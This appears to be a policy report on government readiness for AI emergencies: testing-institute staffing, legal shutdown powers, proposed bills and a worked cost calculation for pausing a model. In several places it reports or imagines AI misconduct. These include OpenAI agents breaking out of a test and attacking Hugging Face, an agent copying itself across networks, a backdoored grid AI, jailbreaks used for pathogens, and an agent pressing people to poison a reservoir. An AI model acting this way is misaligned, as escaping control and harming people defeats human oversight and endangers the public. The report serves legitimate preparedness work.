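A government would weaken its own response if it treated every capable open release as an emergency, because open-weight models can help investigate attacks. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack after commercial models refused. It notes that this also kept the attack data, including the passwords in it, on its own systems. A ministry investigating a theft would need the same secrecy. Neither a foreign developer nor a sudden government order like the one in June can switch off a model that runs on the ministry's own servers.

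Outsiders can also test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. They can repeat one another's work, remove the model's refusals to see how it behaves without them, and keep an old version for comparison. With a closed model, most of this requires the company's agreement. Moonshot adds that free models let more organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. This is plausible, because the owners of such software often can't afford much else.

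Supporters of open weights published an open letter in the summer of 2026. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses it alongside another letter that called for controls on the pace of AI development.

The defensive benefits don't require the newest and strongest model. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation even though it was well behind the leading closed models. A developer that waits to publish its model's weights until defenders have used a comparable closed model for some months therefore reduces the danger and gives up little of the public benefit.

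How long it should wait depends on the ability in question. A software company can fix a known flaw in days, so a few months' head start helps a lot against hacking. Vaccines and systems for detecting outbreaks take much longer to build, so the same head start would help far less against a model that helps people make a pathogen.

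## Do governments have the people, computing power and money?

If officials had one weekend to evaluate an unfamiliar model, read its developer's logs and advise a minister, they might need ten people to run the tests and six to read the logs. Four more would judge the model's answers on biology and chemistry, another four would talk to the developer, the cloud companies and any victims, and two would write the minister's notes. The total would be 26 people, or 52 to cover two twelve-hour shifts a day.

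Britain could probably staff a crisis response. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists more than 100 technical staff. The American centre now called CAISI had just over 20 staff in 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. That was too few to fill one shift.

### The American and British testing bodies

| What an emergency needs | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
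| Technical staff | Slightly more than 20 staff of all kinds in 2025 | More than 100 |
| Money | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Computing power | Rented cloud servers, at least for open-weight models | Priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion |
| Cleared people and buildings | A mandate for unclassified tests; other agencies hold the classified facilities | Some leaders from the intelligence services; little public detail about buildings |
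| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Whoever ran the centre during the Fable 5 dispute in June had therefore been in the job for less than three months. In an emergency, officials need a developer's engineers to take their call and trust them with bad news, and that trust is hard to build so quickly.

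CAISI has stopped publishing its research too. It was still reporting on Chinese models in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

UK AISI's advantage in computing power is harder to judge. Priority access helps in a crisis only if somebody can clear other researchers' work off the machines within an hour or so. The institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

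The extra £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spent it over three years, its annual budget would rise by about 60%. But it may also have more to do. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries on 30 November. A small country could get good testers this way for much less than the cost of building its own institute, but in an international emergency several governments would ask for the same people at the same time.

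Unlike both of these bodies, the EU AI Office has a legal right to access general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. This would help most with an uncooperative developer. The experts would still need contracts, test equipment and a secure place to work, all of which the Commission would have to arrange before the emergency.

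A government also needs someone to answer the phone at 3 am. Neither CAISSI nor UK AISI advertises having such an officer. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for leave and sickness. If each costs $250,000 a year, the desk costs $1.25 million a year, which is an eighth of CAISSI's budget but less than 2% of UK AISI's. An on-call rota would be much cheaper. Six people could take turns carrying the phone for a week, as long as developers had the number and the person on call could wake someone more senior.

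### Moving the testers closer to power

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

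A White House official attributed the October plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This is plausible, because Commerce ordered the June shutdown and no public account shows that anyone consulted the testers first. Testers who work beside the people who decide can correct a mistaken claim before it leads to an order. Supporters also think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

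Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Officials who had already decided to punish a company could also press the centre for evidence against it. An informal arrangement makes both problems worse because outsiders can't tell who is allowed to change a draft. It could also cause confusion in an emergency. President Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as his AI czar in October, so several senior officials might now expect to hear from the testers first.

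Britain made a similar move in July, when the new government abolished the science ministry and moved UK AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. But the institute seems to have gained faster access to the top of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that Leung is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In late November the institute briefed Burnham on the growing risks, and that same weekend he phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

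Burnham then asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. Ministers therefore have some influence over what the institute publishes and when, but the public can compare the testers' words with the prime minister's. The institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. CAISSI's new position would be easier to defend if it also published its findings, even weeks later and without the dangerous details.

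### Why it takes months to bring in an expert

No government is likely to employ every specialist it might need. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways for the American government to bring in outside specialists within days or weeks. The paper comes from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, who argue that hundreds of permanent specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much, and that the people with the most current knowledge usually work outside government.

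They describe seven crises that they considered plausible within two to five years:

- A company's public model works out secret facts about American spy satellites from unclassified sources.
- A military warning system raises false alarms and bypasses the people who are supposed to check them.
- A foreign state activates a hidden flaw in an AI system that protects the power grid.
- An American cyber-espionage agent breaks out of a test and copies itself across networks.
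- Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and put its weights online.
- Someone jailbreaks a closed model and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

The fourth has since happened in a milder form, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face but did not spread around the world. The power-grid case best shows why a government would need several kinds of expert at once. The grid's operators suspect that their AI system is ignoring certain attacks. Leaving it on may help the attacker, but switching it off would remove their main way of spotting attacks during a foreign war. Some experts would have to search the model for a hidden trigger while others designed a manual override and kept the electricity running.

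O'Brien and colleagues sort AI security experts into eight types and list which types each of seven crisis cases requires. The power-grid case requires six. Only people who evaluate models and try to break them are needed in all seven cases, so a government that can fund only a short reserve list should recruit them first.

Hiring is the first source of delay. Even the faster legal routes usually take three to six months, so an expert whom officials telephone on 1 January might start work between April and July. Each route also has a gap:

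| Route | Advantage | Problem in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the lending institution can share the cost | It excludes for-profit companies, including the AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | It can reach people in private companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | It allows a wider range of work | It has no way to share the cost with an employer |

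Security clearance can take longer still. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Past drug use can disqualify people or put them off applying. Usually only American citizens can get a clearance. Most people in the United States with PhD-level knowledge of AI were born abroad, and although some have become citizens, the rule still excludes many of the best candidates.

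A government can reduce this last problem by dividing up the work. Much of the early testing of an open-weight model, for example, involves no secrets, so experts without a clearance could do it in an ordinary office while cleared colleagues handled intelligence about who was using the model.

### Reserve lists and advance clearance

O'Brien and colleagues' most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods. Reservists would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. They would serve as "special government employees", a legal category with looser conflict-of-interest rules for people who work for the government only part of the year.

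As a rough estimate, 100 reservists who each trained for 15 days a year at $1,000 a day would cost $1.5 million. Five people to run the scheme might bring the total to about $2.75 million, not counting any new security investigations. That is more than a quarter of CAISSI's present budget, but the scheme would add 100 people to a centre that had about 20.

The other remedies are smaller. Each agency would list its current AI experts, because O'Brien and colleagues' interviews indicated that no complete list of those with security clearances exists. Officials would add emergency clauses to existing contracts and keep some experts on "zero-hour" agreements, under which they are hired and cleared but work only when called. Congress or the government's personnel office would create a hiring route for AI emergencies. Agencies would speed up clearances by running checks at the same time and accepting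 one another's results, and would recruit people who can tell whether a candidate knows the subject.

The lists and contracts are worth doing first because they need little or no new law. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that any single remedy would be enough, except perhaps the reserve corps. But even the reserve could fail if an attack affected several AI developers at once, because their best security engineers would be busy and the companies might refuse to release them.

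### Borrowing staff from the companies under examination

The developers employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, who know the newest models best. Leading researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, while federal pay stops at six figures. A researcher who leaves a $2 million job for a $200,000 government one gives up $1.8 million in the first year. At the same rates, two weeks of emergency service would cost the researcher about $69,000, which an employer could cover or a wealthy volunteer might accept. Short service therefore makes the pay gap much less important, but it worsens conflicts of interest because the expert still owns shares in the company and will soon return to it.

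The June dispute shows how borrowing staff from AI companies could create conflicts of interest. An Anthropic employee on loan to the government would have had a reason to call the Fable 5 jailbreak trivial, while an OpenAI employee would have gained if a rival's best product stayed offline. A rule that nobody may assess their own employer or its competitors would exclude almost everyone at the leading laboratories. A more practical rule would let borrowed staff set up the model, explain its logs and suggest attacks, but have people with no shares in the industry choose the tests and write the conclusions.

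Permanent staff can have divided loyalties too. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Leung used to run OpenAI's governance team. Their experience is a large part of why the institute is good at its work. A minister told the House of Lords that developers respect the institute and that this "is why it has early access" to their models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But an institute that relies on a developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. Nothing public suggests that UK AISI has softened a finding. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities in developers' models.

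Money and computing power can create the same dependence. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab's main job is to detect biological threats, but in an emergency ministers might well ask its scientists whether one of those companies' models had given someone dangerous advice. Anthropic has also promised computing power for the American government's tests. Officials should keep enough government money available to finish an evaluation if a developer withdraws its help.

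### A larger American centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, or roughly $490 million to $1.05 billion over the five-year congressional authorisation the memo recommends. At its present budget, CAISI would get $50 million over the same period.

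The proposal would give the United States a testing body roughly the size of UK AISI, which already has about as many technical staff and £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the October exchange rate. The US body would also have two things that UK AISI is not publicly known to have.

The first is a formal emergency role. The law would make the centre's director the principal AI risk adviser to the president and the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president on security. The director could put a warning in the president's daily intelligence briefing, contact the national security adviser directly and call an emergency meeting of the council's senior committees. If the law had been in force in June 2026, Amazon could have sent the Fable 5 jailbreak to a team whose director had the staff to test it and the right to brief the president that night.

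However, putting the director's title in law would not protect the director from dismissal. An adviser who can lose the job within days, as CAISI's director did in April, may hesitate to bring the president unwelcome news. The memo includes a review by Congress's auditors after three years, but a fixed term would do more to protect a director who gives unpopular warnings.

The second is a highly secure computing site with no outside connections, where the centre could hold a developer's weights and test them against secret data, such as information about nuclear weapons. The memo cites an estimate that the site would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. At $3 per chip per hour, renting 512 ordinary cloud chips for a 72-hour emergency would cost about $111,000, which even CAISSI could afford. Renting them for a year would cost $13.5 million, more than CAISSI's entire budget.

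Security is a bigger problem than the chips. Under the memo's proposal, the site would meet Level 5, the highest on the RAND scale for protecting weights. The memo also cites a warning that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough. Building the site would therefore require new research, which makes the set-up estimate uncertain. A less secure site would be worse than none if it gave foreign spies a second place to steal the weights.

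The centre could postpone this expense, since most emergency checks don't require a copy of a closed model's weights. The federation itself suggests building up evaluation first and using the Energy Department's laboratories in the meantime. Its target of full capacity by early 2027 now looks unrealistic, because CAISI still had $10 million a year in November 2026.

### National laboratories and standing teams

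The Energy Department's national laboratories already have much of what CAISSI lacks. They do classified work, employ specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. One person O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said the laboratories had more AI expertise than most people realise, though they have trouble recruiting. O'Brien and colleagues consider federally funded research centres, such as RAND and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the easiest outside source of help in the near term, partly because many of their staff already have clearances. These centres are too small to be enough by themselves.

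These institutions could also supply a standing team. The United States already has one, the Nuclear Emergency Support Team. Most of its members are scientists and engineers who have regular jobs at the laboratories, train together and deploy when called. An AI version would differ from a reserve corps mainly in that its members would already have clearances, a secure workplace and an employer that doesn't sell AI models.

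The estimates below are rough, except for the federation's figures for CAISI+. The standing team's cost assumes 40 laboratory scientists who each cost their employer $400,000 a year and spend a tenth of their time on the team.

| Option | Cost | What it would solve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty desk | $1.25 million a year | Somebody receives a warning at night | The officer still needs a team to call |
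| Reserve of 100 outside experts | $2.75 million a year | More people within days, including some who know the newest models | Conflicts of interest, and companies that won't release staff |
| Standing laboratory team | $1.6 million a year, before equipment | Cleared, independent people with secure computers | Less familiarity with developers' systems |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Permanent testers, a secure site and a direct line to the president | Nothing for at least the first few months, and a director whom the president can dismiss |

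A team spread across several laboratories is also harder to lose all at once. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but some have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave.

AI experts' knowledge goes out of date quickly, which weakens the comparison with nuclear emergencies. A radiation detector from 2016 still detects radiation, but ExploitBench became too easy for the best AI models within months. A team that met a few times a year would soon be practising on the wrong problems. If each of the 40 members also spent a month a year on CAISSI's routine evaluations, the cost would rise to about $2.9 million, but the centre would gain the equivalent of more than three full-time testers.

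## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

A testing centre can tell a minister that a model is dangerous, but someone with legal authority has to order the shutdown. As of early December 2026, the United States has no law that deals directly with such an order. The European Union has one, though its procedure is slow, and Britain would have to use general emergency legislation.

| Power | What it can compel | Likely speed | Whom it reaches |
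|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A licence before any foreigner gets access to a model | Hours | Companies under American jurisdiction, but generally not published weights |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing | Up to 30 days of early access, if the developer offers it | Developers that agree to take part |
| EU AI Act | Documents, access for testing, and the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Probably weeks | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
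| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Almost anything that an Act of Parliament could require | Hours, once ministers agree | People and companies in the UK |

Export controls led to the quick shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without a hearing, and a wilful breach can lead to 20 years in prison. Congress has exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review of government action. But the power concerns foreigners' access to technology, so while it suits a model that might help a foreign army, it is poorly suited to an agent that a company's American engineers are running for internal research. It is also of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because the rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download.

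Other American statutes have gaps too. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. That might cover servers rented by a foreign thief. The Communications Act lets the president close wired communications networks, but only during war or the threat of war. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. That act is better suited to gathering information and directing production than to stopping a product, and Congress has to keep renewing it.

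### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed his order on AI and security ten days before the Fable 5 shutdown. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joins can ask whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous only in biology could miss the threshold.

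The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs to send out first. The clearinghouse would help after a theft of model weights, when defenders have many systems to fix at once. It can't stop a model, and companies take part voluntarily.

Some officials had earlier described the plan as an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text rules that out, as nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. But another section leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

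In practice, the arrangement looks less voluntary than the text suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether a developer that joins may still share a model with foreign governments. If such sharing is barred, UK AISI could lose the early access its quickest evaluations depend on. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

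The Federation of American Scientists instead objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake.

### Brussels and London

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model. It can then request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

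The AI Act sets a partial evidence standard. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A panel of independent scientists can also prompt the AI Office to act by sending it a formal alert about a model.

The Act doesn't fix how long each step takes. A developer gets time to answer each request, so the process would probably take weeks with an unwilling company. Withdrawing a model from the European market also leaves it running elsewhere. The Commission's authority is much less certain over a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that led the Hugging Face attack.

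Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is broader and faster. Ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Such damage includes loss of life and disruption to energy, money or communications. The need must be urgent and the regulations proportionate. Ministers could order a British data centre to disconnect a customer, or internet providers to block a service. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even if approved.

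Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the powers do not cover a data centre in Virginia. If a dangerous model were running abroad, the prime minister would have to rely mostly on persuading the company or its government to shut it down.

### What the proposals would add

Since July, several members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic have proposed powers to stop a dangerous model, but none is law yet. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027.

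| Proposal | What would trigger an order | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill, July | A system deemed capable of "catastrophic harm" | The Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
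| California's recommendations, 18 November | An emergency | The state |
| SAFE AI Act outline, 19 November | "A serious and immediate danger" | The commerce secretary |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published procedure for ordering a shutdown. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that version as pending in a House committee. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The secretary would have to give the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would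 have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

In June, this procedure would have forced the Commerce Department to put its reasons in writing. It might not have shortened the shutdown, because one provisional order could have covered all 18 days. A smaller provision in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, might have helped more on the day. It would require large developers to file details for three levels of contact person, which might have avoided the argument over whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive.

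The July version would also have been the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have prevented some improvised orders, but an official could still have used export controls to impose the same restriction by describing it as a matter of foreign access.

Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the new bill keeps a power to block dangerous models and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

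On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" alongside civil penalties and rules that states could strengthen. A full draft followed on 2 December. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the federal bills. But the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary might have the power to halt a model without the evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence.

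Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released. The developer would have to justify the release before the public was using the model, and officials would need emergency orders less often.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for verified protocols that companies could use to contain and shut down their own models. If the state had checked those protocols, it would have some reason to think a shutdown order would work. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

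### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic's bill became public in October, when Politico obtained a copy. It covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom the developers might pay, would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, which is a long time in an emergency. An evaluator who found the danger on the second day of a three-week assessment could apparently wait about three weeks to report it and still meet the deadline.

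Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The government can now improvise with export controls, as it did in June, but under the draft it would have to convince a judge. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill, though the wording it promised to rewrite concerned state laws.

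A month later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further. He wants evaluators inside the laboratories, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Because the wait would be a standing rule, officials would get that time without proving an emergency.

### What would count as a serious and immediate danger?

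A law that uses this phrase alone invites disputes like the one between officials and Anthropic over the Fable 5 jailbreak, in which neither side misused the word "serious". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of the November proposals, which assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it.

Whether a risk is "serious" depends partly on how much harm it could cause. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use almost the same figures for this, and they resemble those in California's SB 53. Investigators can apply such figures after a disaster, but no test of a model produces an estimate of deaths. Tests show whether a model can take over a simulated network, or whether biologists think its advice would work. Officials need to agree beforehand which test results are evidence of a risk that large.

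"Immediate" is harder to interpret. Suppose a jailbroken model gives good advice about a pathogen today, and the person who asked needs six months in a laboratory to use it. If "immediate" refers to the deaths, the danger isn't immediate yet, and by the time it is, switching off the model will achieve nothing. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem because its test is whether the catastrophic *risk* is "present or impending". On that reading, the risk is present as soon as people can get the advice.

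The danger a model poses also has to be compared with what is already available. The FRONTIER Act counts help with a weapon only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". On the public evidence, the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably have failed that test, because eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The July "kill switch" bill sets a much looser trigger. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would cover systems deemed capable of catastrophic harm, which might describe every leading model even when nothing has gone wrong.

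An agency could give the phrase a technical meaning by publishing a short list of findings that justify an order. For example:

- Using a reported jailbreak on an ordinary customer account, testers get the model to complete several exploits that no downloadable model can complete, and a second team repeats the result.
- Biologists who don't know which model wrote which answer judge that the model solves problems that usually defeat beginners, and that the best downloadable model doesn't.
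- A copy of an AI agent is running on a machine that its developer can't reach, and records from a victim or cloud company confirm this.

The misuse findings require both an ability and an open route to using it, so a high score in a laboratory would not be enough. Hugging Face's records might have been enough for the loss-of-control finding in July, but the damage was far below $1 billion. A runaway agent with weak abilities may not justify shutting down a whole service, so that finding would still need an estimate of what the agent could do next.

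The details would have to change every few months as models improve, so they belong in rules that testers can update quickly, not in a statute. Because some dangers won't be on any list, a law could also let the secretary act on other evidence, but for a shorter time and with a fuller written explanation.

### A worked decision

Suppose a model may be giving attackers dangerous help. Switching it off for ten days would cost 1 unit, which might stand for £100 million, and would avert 200 units of harm if the danger is real. With a probability p that it is real, the shutdown is worth ordering when

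p × 200 > 1

The threshold is therefore 0.5%. If officials put the probability at 1%, the expected loss is 2 from leaving the model on and 1 from switching it off.

Whether officials should wait a day for a better test depends on how much of the harm could happen during that day. The table assumes that p is 1%, that the test is always right, that each day of shutdown causes a loss of 0.1, and that a shutdown prevents all the harm still to come.

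| Choice | Expected cost if a tenth of the harm would come on day one | Expected cost if half would |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on for ten days | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Switch it off for ten days | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leave it on during the test, then decide | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Switch it off during the test, then decide | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If the harm would arrive evenly over time, waiting with the model on is far better than immediately ordering a ten-day shutdown. If half of the harm could arrive on the first day, waiting is slightly worse. In both cases, the best option is to switch the model off for one day while testing it. This pause makes sense whenever the probability p times the first day's harm is more than 0.1. If half the harm could come that day, a probability above 0.1% is enough.

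Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If officials start with a 1% probability that the model is dangerous, a pass lowers it to about 0.2%, and they should restore the model. A fail raises it to about 14%, and they should keep the model off. But if they start at 5%, even a pass leaves the probability at about 1.1%, which is still above the threshold. Neither result would change the decision, so they need a better test before they can safely switch the model back on.

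The probability of disaster is the least reliable input. In a single weekend, nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance. By the earlier calculation for runs of failures, testers would need about 600 attempts without a success to show that a model's success rate is below 0.5%, and even a successful attack in a test falls far short of a catastrophe.

A large enough harm can also outweigh every other consideration. If someone claims that 200 million units are at stake, a chance of one in 200 million would justify a shutdown, and no evidence could rule out a chance that small. This is a good reason to require a demonstrated ability, such as one from the list above, before doing the calculation.

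The calculation also treats each decision separately. If officials acted every time the probability was exactly 0.5%, about 199 of every 200 shutdowns would turn out to be needless. Companies would resist the orders, and hospitals would stop relying on the models. The calculation should include these effects, but they are hard to quantify.

The number 200 represents the harm the shutdown would avert, which may be less than the harm the model could do. If attackers could get 95% of the same help elsewhere, the averted harm would fall to 10 and the threshold would rise to 10%. Once the weights are public, the threshold may rise so far that an order isn't worth giving.

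### Ministers or judges?

The best argument for letting a minister act alone is that a day's delay can matter, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A minister may also have intelligence that the government can't show in open court. Loveless, the export lawyer, notes that the export rules for chips and encryption have had decades to settle, while those for models that change weekly and reach the whole world at once have barely begun to. Someone will have to use judgement until the rules for models are settled.

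A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the government shows that immediate and irreparable injury would otherwise follow. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. Judges can also read secret evidence in private and appoint their own experts.

The government would need a sworn statement from somebody who had tested the model, and no public account shows that the Commerce Department had one on 12 June. This requirement seems useful because it would expose that gap before a shutdown, but it would be dangerous if there were too few testers to finish in time.

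A judge's approval also offers some protection against political misuse. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models when it issued the June order. Whatever the motive then, the same power would let a president punish a company for refusing a contract, or take a chatbot offline before an election because of its answers. A president might get the same result by privately threatening an order, which a court couldn't review unless someone made the threat public.

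A government could also show favouritism by leaving a friendly company's model running after government testers had found a clear danger. Courts would do little about this, since there would be no shutdown order to challenge. Published criteria for a shutdown would help more, because outsiders could ask why officials had not acted when a model met them.

ARI (2026) argued more broadly for such standards in a September letter to senators, whose signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause. The signatories want government to set binding rules and require independent audits, because voluntary transparency lets companies decide what to disclose. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but objects to a company drafting the test for its own liability.

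Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. So the practical disagreement is largely about who decides in the first few days and how soon someone else reviews that decision. A reasonable compromise would let the commerce secretary stop a model for 72 hours on a written finding signed by a named tester, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Many of the most useful tests can produce results within that time. The 45 days in the FRONTIER Act are hard to justify on technical grounds, unless the extra time is for repairs.

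None of this would settle a conflict between governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, so a governor's order could take a model away from users everywhere, including a federal agency using it to defend its own networks.

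## What emergency plans have been proposed, and have they been rehearsed?

Besides ordering a shutdown, officials responding to an AI crisis have to decide who leads, whom to warn and what to tell other governments. They will do this faster if they have agreed on a plan beforehand. Researchers have proposed several such plans since 2024, and China has added AI to the system it uses for other disasters. There is much less public evidence of rehearsals, and all of it describes tabletop discussions.

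### Four sets of proposals

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues studied three hypothetical emergencies: a loss of control, a theft of model weights, and a jailbreak that helps people develop a biological weapon. For each, they wrote a plausible scenario, asked how the American government would detect and respond to the threat, and listed the gaps. In the loss-of-control scenario, a new model speeds up a company's AI research about tenfold. A few employees worry about national security but don't know whom in government to tell.

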